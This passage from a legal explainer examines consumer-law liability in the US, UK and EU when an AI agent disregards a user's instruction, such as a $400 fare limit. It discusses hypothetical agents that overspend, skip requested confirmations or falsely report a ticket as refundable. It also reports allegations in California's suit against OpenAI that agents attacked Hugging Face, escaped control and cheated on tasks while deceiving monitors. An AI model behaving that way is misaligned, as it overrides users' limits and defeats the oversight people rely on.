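| Utah | $2,000, the statutory minimum for an individual claim |
| California | Probably only subscription fees under the Unfair Competition Law, but $620 and possibly punitive damages under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act |

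California's Unfair Competition Law is broadly worded, but private claimants can generally recover only money that the defendant obtained from them, and here the airline got the fare. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages but covers only listed practices in the sale of goods and services, and courts have sometimes held that software is neither.

The traveller may also have trouble proving causation. In some states, they would have to show that they relied on the provider's claim, which is difficult for someone who subscribed on a friend's recommendation and never saw the slogan. New York lets individuals sue over deception but leaves purely unfair practices to its attorney general. Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers can also limit private lawsuits.

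Those clauses do not bind a state attorney general. In California, the state can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of the 2,000 overpayments in the earlier example as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 million, more than eleven times what the customers lost.

Under Utah's S.B. 149, in force since May 2024, a company accused of violating the state's consumer protection statutes cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act. Because the rule covers acts as well as statements, it suits agents better than a law covering only statements would. Like California's AB 316, it removes a defence without creating a new claim.

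The traveller would still have to prove a violation of another Utah statute. Many of the deceptive practices listed in the state's main consumer law require the business to have acted knowingly or intentionally, a requirement section 5 does not have. A provider could therefore accept full responsibility for what its agent did and still argue that it did not know the agent would ignore the $400 limit. The obvious rebuttal would be records of earlier complaints about the same fault.

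## What do regulators in the United Kingdom and European Union expect?

The UK and the EU prohibit unfair commercial practices in similar terms because the British rules originally implemented an EU directive. The current British rules are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. A business breaks the Act if it misleads consumers, or treats them with less skill and care than they can reasonably expect, in a way that is likely to change the average consumer's decisions about a product. Neither the Act nor the directive mentions AI agents. UK regulators published several documents in 2026 on how the existing rules apply to agents, but none creates a new legal duty.

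### The CMA's guidance for businesses

Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law. It can order compensation and fine the company up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), by the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, counts 20 investigations by October 2026. In the previous six months, the CMA had imposed over £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in redress.

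The guidance of 9 March 2026 is for businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. The CMA says a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A shop whose agent refuses a valid refund therefore can't send the customer to the model's developer. The comparison with employees determines who is responsible for a mistake, but not whether the mistake was unlawful. It is also of little help with the customer's own agent. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* notes that the CMA does not discuss whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense, or question the validity of purchases an agent makes for a consumer.

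The CMA expects businesses to test an agent before release and suggests two methods. A unit test checks one specific behaviour, such as whether any result exceeds £30 when the customer's limit is £30. An A/B test gives two versions of the agent to different groups of users and compares the results. After release, a person should actively check that the agent makes correct decisions. If the agent makes incorrect decisions that could break the law, the business should act quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

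The CMA gives the example of an agent that sometimes overlooks a shop's extended returns policy, so it may refuse refunds that customers are entitled to. The CMA also warns businesses not to make it difficult for people to exercise their rights. An agent would do this if it kept offering discounts to a customer who had asked to cancel.

Pricing rules could help when a personal agent exceeds a spending limit because a shop hid part of the price. Obscured fees were probably why Operator gave Fowler the wrong total for his eggs. The 2024 Act requires advertised prices to include all unavoidable charges. If a British shop left out compulsory fees and an agent overspent as a result, the shop would share the blame with the provider.

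### A comparison agent that ignores the customer's criteria

Another CMA example, similar to the flight example, is a deal comparison service whose AI agent asks customers what they want, then recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA says the results should match the customer's criteria, and the business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. If the agent "keeps including deals which do not match the customer's search criteria", the CMA says the business should quickly refine the relevant prompts and workflows.

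The Act prohibits misleading people, which is not quite the same as disregarding their instructions. Suppose a customer wants broadband for at most £30 a month, on a contract of no more than 12 months, and the agent recommends a £28 deal that lasts 24 months. If the agent presents this deal as a match, the customer may sign up for a year longer than they wanted, and the business has probably misled them. If the agent clearly says that the price is good but the contract is too long, it has hardly misled anyone, even though it recommended a deal the customer had ruled out.

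The CMA does not set an acceptable error rate or a deadline for repairs. The example also does not require the business to:

- take the agent offline until it works;
- tell customers who have already chosen a mismatched deal;
- compensate those customers without an order to do so;
- enforce the criteria with ordinary code.

The words "keeps including" describe a repeated fault that the business has noticed. A business can't avoid the problem by not checking for faults, because the CMA also expects it to review the agent's answers and customers' complaints regularly. But the example does not show whether a single mismatched deal would break the law.

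Refining the prompt is a weak fix if the agent has already disregarded a clear instruction, since a prompt cannot block an action. The CMA's reference to "workflows" could include a stronger fix, such as a filter that removes every deal above £30 or longer than 12 months before the customer sees the list. When the criteria are this simple, a business that repeatedly reworded its prompt instead of adding a filter would struggle to show that it had acted with reasonable skill and care.

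### An agent that buys

A customer of the comparison service can still reject a bad recommendation. The research paper the CMA published the same day ends with a case study in which the agent can act without the customer checking each deal. The agent monitors prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and makes purchases "within user-defined constraints". It also alerts the customer before high-impact or irreversible decisions.

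The risks the CMA lists include the agent switching the customer to a deal that doesn't reflect their preferences, and hidden incentives influencing its recommendations. The safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, human oversight, a process for resolving complaints, and strong audit logs. The CMA says the logs can help a business show that it acted swiftly when something went wrong. It does not say that customers should get a copy, although the traveller would need one to prove the $400 limit.

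The last safeguard on the list is "clear accountability including liability if agent acts outside customer instructions". This is the closest the CMA has come to addressing who should pay for the $620 ticket, but the paper calls the safeguards illustrative and does not state who would be liable, for how much or under what law. Ashurst reads the phrase as a recommendation that the business accept liability. That makes sense because the list is addressed to businesses, but the traveller could not base a claim on a recommendation.

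The paper also does not define "high-risk". A $620 non-refundable fare would presumably qualify for most households, while a £12 grocery order might not. If a customer has asked the agent to check before every purchase, it should do so whether or not the purchase counts as high-risk. The CMA is unlikely to push for detailed rules soon, since the paper rejects "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of AI as a threat to innovation and growth.

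### Personal agents and the launch of Muse

The regulators turned to personal agents in the autumn, as Meta prepared to launch Muse in the UK. The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom, which together make up the DRCF, issued a joint statement on 30 October. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes each regulator's work, how the regulators will cooperate, and how existing law applies to personal agents.

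On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers, including the chancellor and the minister for AI, about what the regulators expect of companies that launch these agents. The regulators want companies to talk to them "early and openly" before a launch. Some companies had done so, but engagement had not been consistent across the regulators, according to a passage quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026). Loosemore, a former government digital official, welcomed the letter but criticised the government for not publishing its own position on agents that use public services on people's behalf. An agent that fills in a benefits claim incorrectly could cost its user more than one that buys the wrong flight.

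In a statement on 24 November, the day Muse launched in the UK, the CMA (2026) told suppliers that the way they present a personal agent must match how it works. They should warn customers about its risks and limitations at sign-up, and again during use when relevant. Customers should be able to control the agent easily and understand how their choices will affect its actions. A provider whose agent accepts the instruction "ask me before paying" but has no way to enforce it would struggle to meet this last expectation.

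The CMA also says that terms should match the marketing and "should not contain surprises" about who is responsible when something goes wrong. OpenAI's rules for agents make users responsible for purchases. If an advertisement says that an agent stays within the customer's budget, a clause that makes the customer pay whenever the agent overspends is such a surprise. After several weeks of discussions with the CMA, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. The regulator did not describe the changes, and it is still reviewing how Muse works in practice.

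The CMA advises consumers to check how much an agent can do without asking, and to start with the most limited mode. This is sensible, but it could help a provider argue that a customer who chose a less restrictive mode accepted the risk. That argument would not work against the traveller, who explicitly asked for a confirmation. The regulators have also opened an online form for people to report their experiences with agents, which could eventually reveal smaller losses that the press does not cover.

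According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta is responsible for making Muse comply with data protection law and has agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting. Data protection law may be more useful to the photo owner than to the traveller. It requires organisations that process personal data to protect it against accidental loss or destruction, and it allows compensation for distress, which English contract law seldom does. The owner would have to show that the provider was processing the photos and lacked appropriate safeguards. If the agent worked on files stored on the owner's laptop, the provider would probably deny that it was processing them.

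### The Financial Conduct Authority

The FCA regulates banks, payment companies and other financial firms. Its web page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) sets out what it expects of these firms and of technology companies that want to offer financial agents. In *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, Albu (2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

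A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need the FCA's authorisation if its agent provides payment services, arranges credit or gives financial advice. An authorised firm must follow the Consumer Duty, which requires it to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Overspending by an agent is clearly foreseeable. Customers cannot sue over a breach of the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order a firm to pay compensation. The traveller generally cannot complain to the ombudsman about a provider that needs no authorisation. It is unclear whether an agent that only types a card number into an airline's website is providing a payment service.

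An authorised firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if the firm bought the AI system from someone else. They have to understand how much autonomy the system has and which controls it needs.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. It should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liability it would take on. If a bank recorded the $400 limit as part of the agreed way of giving consent, a $620 payment would be much easier to challenge as unauthorised. Banks may therefore prefer to block agents, as several American banks have, or to accept them without asking about limits.

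The FCA has also published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), a page on AI in general that the FCA first published in October and updated on 1 December. The examples come from supervision and from programmes in which firms test AI systems with the regulator's help. They are not rules, but a firm that has done something the FCA calls poor practice will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The FCA said in late November that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

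### What binds companies in the UK

The regulators mix legal requirements with recommendations, sometimes in the same paragraph. "Must" usually refers to an existing law, while "should" can refer either to a step the regulator considers necessary to comply with the law or to good practice.

| What companies are told | Where it comes from | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not mislead consumers or treat them without professional care | 2024 Act | Yes, with fines and compensation orders |
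| Make results match the customer's criteria and repair faults quickly | CMA guidance, March 2026 | No, but it indicates how the CMA would apply the Act |
| Get confirmation for high-risk actions and keep audit logs | CMA research paper, March 2026 | No, these are illustrations |
| Do not surprise customers about who is responsible | CMA statement, November 2026 | Not by itself, but the law on unfair terms is |
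| Avoid causing foreseeable harm | FCA's Consumer Duty | Yes, for authorised firms |
| Find out what a customer's agent is allowed to do | FCA page, November 2026 | No, but ignoring it could contribute to a breach of the Duty |
| Report to the data protection regulator on Muse | ICO statement, November 2026 | No, Meta volunteered |

The CMA chooses which cases to pursue and does not rule on individual complaints, so the traveller may have to sue. The British rules on private claims for unfair practices, which date from 2014, allow damages for misleading actions and aggressive selling, but not for omissions or a lack of professional care. The traveller would therefore need to show that a false statement, such as a promise that the agent always asks before paying, was a significant reason for subscribing.

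### How the EU directive applies

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers what a company does before, during and after a sale, so it applies to both an agent's advertising and its behaviour after the customer subscribes. A customer whose agent disregards an instruction could rely on three of its rules, most of which have close equivalents in the British Act.

The rule on misleading actions is the simplest to use. A provider breaks it by giving false or deceptive information, such as about the results customers can expect, that is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise make. The agent's own messages probably count as the provider's information. For example, if an agent reports that it has bought a refundable ticket when the ticket is non-refundable, the customer may miss the chance to cancel.

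In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a wrong answer to a single customer could be a misleading practice, even if the company made an honest mistake and the customer could have found the correct information himself. A Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, and he cancelled a few days too late and had to pay about €18 more. A provider therefore can't dismiss an agent's false report as one failure in 10,000. However, the case concerned a false statement, and an agent that pays $620 against its instructions without telling the customer hasn't made one.

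The rule on misleading omissions covers some of these silent failures. A company must not leave out or obscure information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. If a provider knows that its agent skips one requested confirmation in 100, customers need to know this before they give the agent a payment card. A provider that has never measured the rate has less to disclose, so this rule does little to encourage testing.

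The requirement of professional diligence fills part of that gap. It prohibits conduct that falls below the skill and care reasonably expected of a trader, judged by honest market practice or good faith, and that is likely to materially distort consumers' decisions. Because the standard includes good faith, a provider can't necessarily defend itself by showing that its competitors are just as careless. In guidance from 2021, the European Commission said that traders should make sure their interface design does not distort consumers' decisions. A chat window that replies "I'll ask first" arguably does distort them if nothing ensures that the agent will ask.

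All three rules depend on a decision by the consumer, which is a problem when software does the buying. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, ask whether the tests of the "average consumer" and the "transactional decision" will still be appropriate, since lawmakers designed them for human behaviour. In the flight example, the provider could argue that the traveller never decided to spend $620, so there was no decision to distort.

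The traveller can answer by pointing to an earlier decision, such as subscribing, connecting a card or leaving the agent to work alone. The Court of Justice has interpreted "transactional decision" broadly. *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) concerned a supermarket that advertised a discounted laptop it did not have in stock, and the court held that even entering a shop can be a transactional decision. Handing a booking to an agent is at least as close to a purchase as entering a shop is. The argument works well if the provider's claims encouraged the traveller to rely on the agent, but poorly if the traveller would have used it anyway.

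A court need not treat a customer as careless for trusting an agent that has worked well 50 times. The provider might also argue that the average consumer, whom the law considers reasonably observant, would have watched the agent. But in *Compass Banca* (2024), the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a consumer's decisions, and trusting a machine because it has worked well before is a familiar bias.

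The directive also bans a list of practices without requiring proof that they affected anyone's decision. One is showing search results without disclosing that a company paid for a higher ranking. A provider that secretly takes money to put certain airlines at the top of its agent's results would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the agent books a flight without showing any results.

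Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. These remedies also cover omissions and a lack of professional diligence, which the British rules on private claims do not. The details depend on national law, and the traveller must still show that the practice caused the loss. Consumer organisations can also bring a single action for many customers, which is useful when each has lost only €200. The maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned when national authorities take coordinated action against a cross-border practice, compared with the CMA's maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover.

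### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds little protection for someone whose agent bought the wrong ticket. It gives consumers no right to compensation and contains no general rule that an agent must follow its user's instructions.

The EU AI Act's most detailed requirements, including human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping, apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance. An agent that books flights or tidies files is not normally high-risk, but one that a bank uses to reject loan applications may be, and the applicant can then have a right to an explanation of the decision.

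The Act also prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. An agent that overspends by mistake has not manipulated anyone, and even one that deliberately steers a customer toward a more expensive fare might not cause enough harm to fall under the ban.

Some of the Act's general provisions may help indirectly. Companies must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. This makes it easier for customers to recognise that a shop's AI agent handled their complaint. Developers of general-purpose models must also tell the companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. A company that was warned that a model follows instructions unreliably could hardly claim to be surprised when it disregards them. Anyone can report a suspected violation of the Act to the national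 authority, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions over violations that harm consumers.

The new EU product liability directive, which applies to newer software, gives the photo owner a much more direct claim than the AI Act does.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act is a planned EU law on how companies treat consumers online. It follows a review of consumer law that the European Commission completed in October 2024. In that review, the Commission estimated that problematic online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

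The plans mainly concern manipulative interfaces, addictive design, unfair personalisation, influencer marketing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Rules on interfaces and personalisation could cover an agent that steers customers toward expensive products, but accidentally ignoring a price limit is a different problem. The review also discussed easing the burden of proof when a company controls the technical evidence. That could help the traveller and the photo owner, whose claims may depend on records only the provider holds.

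The Commission's proposal will not bind any company until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. Reaching agreement often takes more than a year, and companies usually get more time after that to comply.

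## What have the early court cases decided?

No court appears to have ruled on a claim that an AI agent disregarded a customer's explicit instruction, and no such settlement or pending lawsuit seems to be public. In August 2026, Judge Smith found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* The table lists the four closest cases, in which only Jake Moffatt sued as a customer, and he won.

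| Case | Who sued whom | What the AI system did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Customer v. airline | Described a refund that did not exist | Customer won in 2024 |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Shop v. provider | Shopped on Amazon with customers' permission | Appeals court lifted a ban on the agent, and the lawsuit continues |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Job applicant v. software supplier | Allegedly screened out applicants unlawfully | Judge let part of the case proceed |
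| *California v. OpenAI* | State v. developer | Attacked another company's platform during testing | State filed its complaint in November 2026 |

### The airline's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused his claim. It pointed out that the chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, and offered him a $200 coupon. Moffatt declined it and went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

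Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fare he had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

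The decision does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia. Rivers also did not decide whether a clear warning beside the chat window would have protected the airline. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in a Georgia state court, a journalist had received ChatGPT output falsely stating that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had received warnings about errors and had not believed the claim. In Germany, by contrast, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary order in September 2025 that barred xAI from spreading a false claim, generated by its chatbot Grok, about the funding of the campaign group Campact. Neither Walters nor Campact sought relief as a customer.

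An OpenAI customer who owns a business has sued the company, Daily Journal reports, alleging that ChatGPT gave her faulty legal guidance that left her intellectual property poorly protected. She claims that OpenAI misrepresented what the model could do and violated consumer protection laws in California and Colorado. She also argues that OpenAI should be bound by a contract that the chatbot tried to sign. As in the flight example, the defendant is the company that supplied the AI system, not a shop that used it. But she is complaining about bad advice, and none of the reported claims involves ChatGPT ignoring an instruction.

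### False statements and wrong purchases

Moffatt's victory only partly helps the traveller in the flight example. Moffatt sued the company that sold him the ticket, over a false statement on its own website. The traveller's airline made no false statement, so the traveller has to sue the agent's provider, under a subscription contract that may cap or exclude liability for the loss. Moffatt's loss was also easy to calculate, because the airline had a published bereavement fare.

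The traveller would have a claim more like Moffatt's if they had missed the chance to cancel because the agent falsely described the ticket as refundable. The provider would cite its warnings about errors, as OpenAI did in the Walters case. Those warnings are a stronger defence to a claim about the false description than to one about the payment, because a customer can check a statement before relying on it, but the traveller had no chance to check the payment before the agent made it.

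A customer is in a stronger position when a company's agent takes the wrong action. Suppose a hotel's agent cancels a booking that the guest told it to keep. The guest can claim for breach of their contract with the hotel, whether or not the agent told them anything false. The hotel's software supplier may have agreed to cover such losses, but Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as saying that such agreements "do not bind consumers or regulators". The guest can still sue the hotel and leave it to recover the money from its supplier.

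### Can a customer let an agent into a shop?

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow this. The Assistant used the site anyway and did not identify itself as an AI agent, which made it harder to block. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In March 2026, a district judge decided that the customers' permission was probably not enough without Amazon's, and granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The appeals court suspended the injunction before it could take effect.

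On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside. The judges noted that the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

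A provider could quote this ruling to argue that the traveller, not the provider, bought the $620 ticket. But the judges decided only who had accessed a computer. They said they were not addressing whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims.

Parts of the opinion may help the traveller. Perplexity had argued that the Assistant has no intent "apart from what the user directs it to do". A provider that argues this will find it awkward to explain a purchase the user had ruled out. The judges also noted that the Assistant relies on instructions from Perplexity's servers. If the traveller's agent worked the same way, the instruction to pay for the ticket would have come from the provider's servers.

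The judges discussed bad purchases only once. Amazon claimed that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, which would harm Amazon's relationship with customers. Smith considered the harm too abstract to support an injunction. The argument concerned Amazon's reputation, and nobody asked the court to decide who should reimburse a customer.

The ruling may not extend to agents built differently. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the assessment was preliminary and that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy or a direct connection to the shop. An agent that runs its browser on the provider's servers has such a connection. Commenting on McCarthy's analysis in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts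 to examine what providers do to help their users. He suggests that at some undefined point, the provider becomes the one who legally acts. He also wonders where the decision leaves users, since Amazon might pursue them instead.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the Assistant out, as MediaPost reports in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had also started blocking Meta's Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

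The switch to contract law matters to customers because they are the ones who accepted Amazon's conditions. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon can still use its user terms to regulate access. A customer who uses a prohibited agent may therefore breach those terms before the agent buys anything. If the agent then orders the wrong product, Amazon has one more reason to refuse a goodwill refund, though the breach should not remove a statutory right to return the goods.

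### When the supplier is the agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and none of them hired him. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. She reasoned that anti-discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and that Workday could count as one because employers had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She distinguished that role from the role of software that merely applies an employer's criteria. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether Workday had discriminated.

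The judge treated the company that supplied the software as the agent. The traveller would need a court to do the same in order to argue that a provider has a duty to follow its customers' instructions. When a provider's software searches for flights, picks one and pays for it, the provider is arguably doing a job that the traveller would once have given to a travel agent.

The comparison has limits. Mobley was an outsider suing the employers' alleged agent, whereas the traveller would be suing their own agent. The judge was also interpreting employment statutes that mention agents, and no such statute applies to flight bookings. The argument could also hurt the traveller in a dispute with the airline, which might reply that an agent with the traveller's card had apparent authority to buy the ticket.

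### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face that July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its civil code's rules against public nuisances, which are interferences with rights shared by a whole community. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

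Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but has publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

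According to the complaint, as quoted by Boone, OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to addressing disregarded instructions. But the attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, so no customer's spending limit or prohibition was involved. A victory for California would still help customers argue that a provider deceives them if it advertises control over its agents that it doesn't have.

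Bonta wants court orders, civil penalties, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits. None of these remedies would normally repay the price of a ticket an agent bought from an airline.

Private organisations have also sued. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which it filed with three other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The four groups want court orders, not damages.

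These groups may first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. The traveller, who has lost $620, would meet it more easily.

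### Why few disputes reach a judgment

The lack of rulings is weak evidence about how often customers have a complaint, because many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Fowler's unwanted eggs cost $31.43, and the lowest fee for filing a small claim in California is $30. He would get the fee back if he won, but not the hours he spent on the case.

Companies can also end small disputes cheaply. The British shop whose chatbot promised an 80% discount refunded the customer's deposit. Air Canada would have avoided the best-known ruling on chatbots if Moffatt had accepted its coupon. Larger cases may settle too, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did before an appeals court could review it.

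Other complaints go to banks. Eaton, a specialist in payment disputes, expects more of them if agents make purchases without customers noticing, because people often dispute charges they don't recognize or want, according to TechRound. Her business depends on such disputes, but the prediction is plausible. Banks decide these disputes privately, and their decisions create no precedent. Arbitrators, who hear most disputes under OpenAI's American terms, usually decide in private as well, and small claims judges often give no written reasons.

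A class action could combine thousands of small losses into a case worth a lawyer's time. The lawyers would need to find many customers whose agents failed in a similar way, and usually only the provider can count these customers.

### What the traveller would have to prove

To recover the $620 from the provider, the traveller needs a legal claim, such as breach of a promise to ask before paying. They would also have to convince the court that four facts are more likely true than not.

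| Fact | Best evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller gave the instruction | The full conversation, with times | Traveller and provider |
| The agent received it | The model's input before the payment | Provider |
| The agent acted against it | A log of the agent's actions, plus the order and payment records | Provider has the log, while the airline and bank have the other records |
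| The traveller lost money as a result | Receipt, fare conditions and prices of alternative flights | Traveller and airline |

The instruction is the easiest to prove. A screenshot of the $400 limit helps, but the provider could argue that a later message replaced it, so the traveller should save the whole conversation. A customer who spoke to the agent aloud may have only an automatic transcript, which could contain mistakes.

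Proving that the agent received the instruction is harder. The message may still be visible on the traveller's screen after the system has dropped it from the model's input. In a contract claim, the traveller can reply that they gave the instruction through the provider's app and that losing it was the provider's failure. The reason the instruction was lost matters more in a negligence claim, because the traveller would have to identify what a careful provider would have done differently.

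The traveller must also show that the agent paid for the ticket. An agent that uses the traveller's browser and login can leave almost the same traces as a person. The Assistant did not identify itself to Amazon, and if the traveller's agent behaved the same way, the airline's records may show only that a customer bought a ticket. TechRound quotes Eaton as saying that the payments industry has always treated the click as "the signal of intent". The provider's log could show whether the traveller or the agent clicked.

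To prove the loss, the traveller has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had obeyed. A traveller who would otherwise have stayed at home could claim the whole $620. The smaller figure of $220 assumes that a suitable ticket was available for $400. If the traveller took the flight and every ticket that day cost at least $620, the provider could argue that the traveller lost nothing.

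Fares change quickly, so the traveller should record the alternatives on the day, though the airline may have better records. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to keep old versions of their pages, price histories and transaction records, so that they can distinguish what a site displayed from how an AI tool interpreted it. This advice is meant to protect retailers, but the same records could help the traveller prove that the website clearly marked the fare as non-refundable.

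A customer can ask for some of the provider's records without suing. In the UK and the EU, data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. California's privacy law gives a similar right against larger companies. The customer's conversation with the agent should qualify as personal data, but the provider's hidden settings probably do not. In a lawsuit, a court may order the provider to disclose more, although American small claims courts allow little of this. The EU's new disclosure rules for defective products would not help with a purely financial loss.

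Even a state can have trouble getting records. Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A single customer has far less leverage, but a prompt written request to the provider to preserve the logs can still help, because American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit.

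Moffatt proved his case with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and no technical evidence. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A provider that withholds its agent's log would take a similar risk, since a court may infer that the log supports the customer. The traveller would still need the conversation and the payment record before a court could draw that inference.

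Fortune (2026) published a proposal that would make such cases much easier to prove. The retailer, the payment service and the provider would each keep a tamper-evident record with the same reference number for the task, and the provider would also keep the customer's instruction. The customer would get a plain-language receipt of what the agent did. With these records, the traveller could match the $400 limit to the $620 payment without reconstructing what happened in between.

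## Should the law require agents to meet a standard for following instructions?

No law in force in the United States, the UK or the EU appears to require AI agents to follow their users' instructions at a measured rate. Most existing rules apply after a loss and depend on whether a company broke a promise, was careless or misled someone. An instruction-adherence standard would set in advance how reliably a provider's agent must follow explicit instructions, or which safeguards it must have.

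OpenAI has a voluntary rule of this kind. Its Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how its models should behave, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of that intent. But the Model Spec sets no minimum rate at which models must follow instructions and gives customers no right to compensation, and OpenAI can change it at any time.

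### The AI AGENT Act

The closest proposal to a legal standard is a bill from US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. He published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. According to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which does not appear to have voted on it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which a senator would have to reintroduce the bill.

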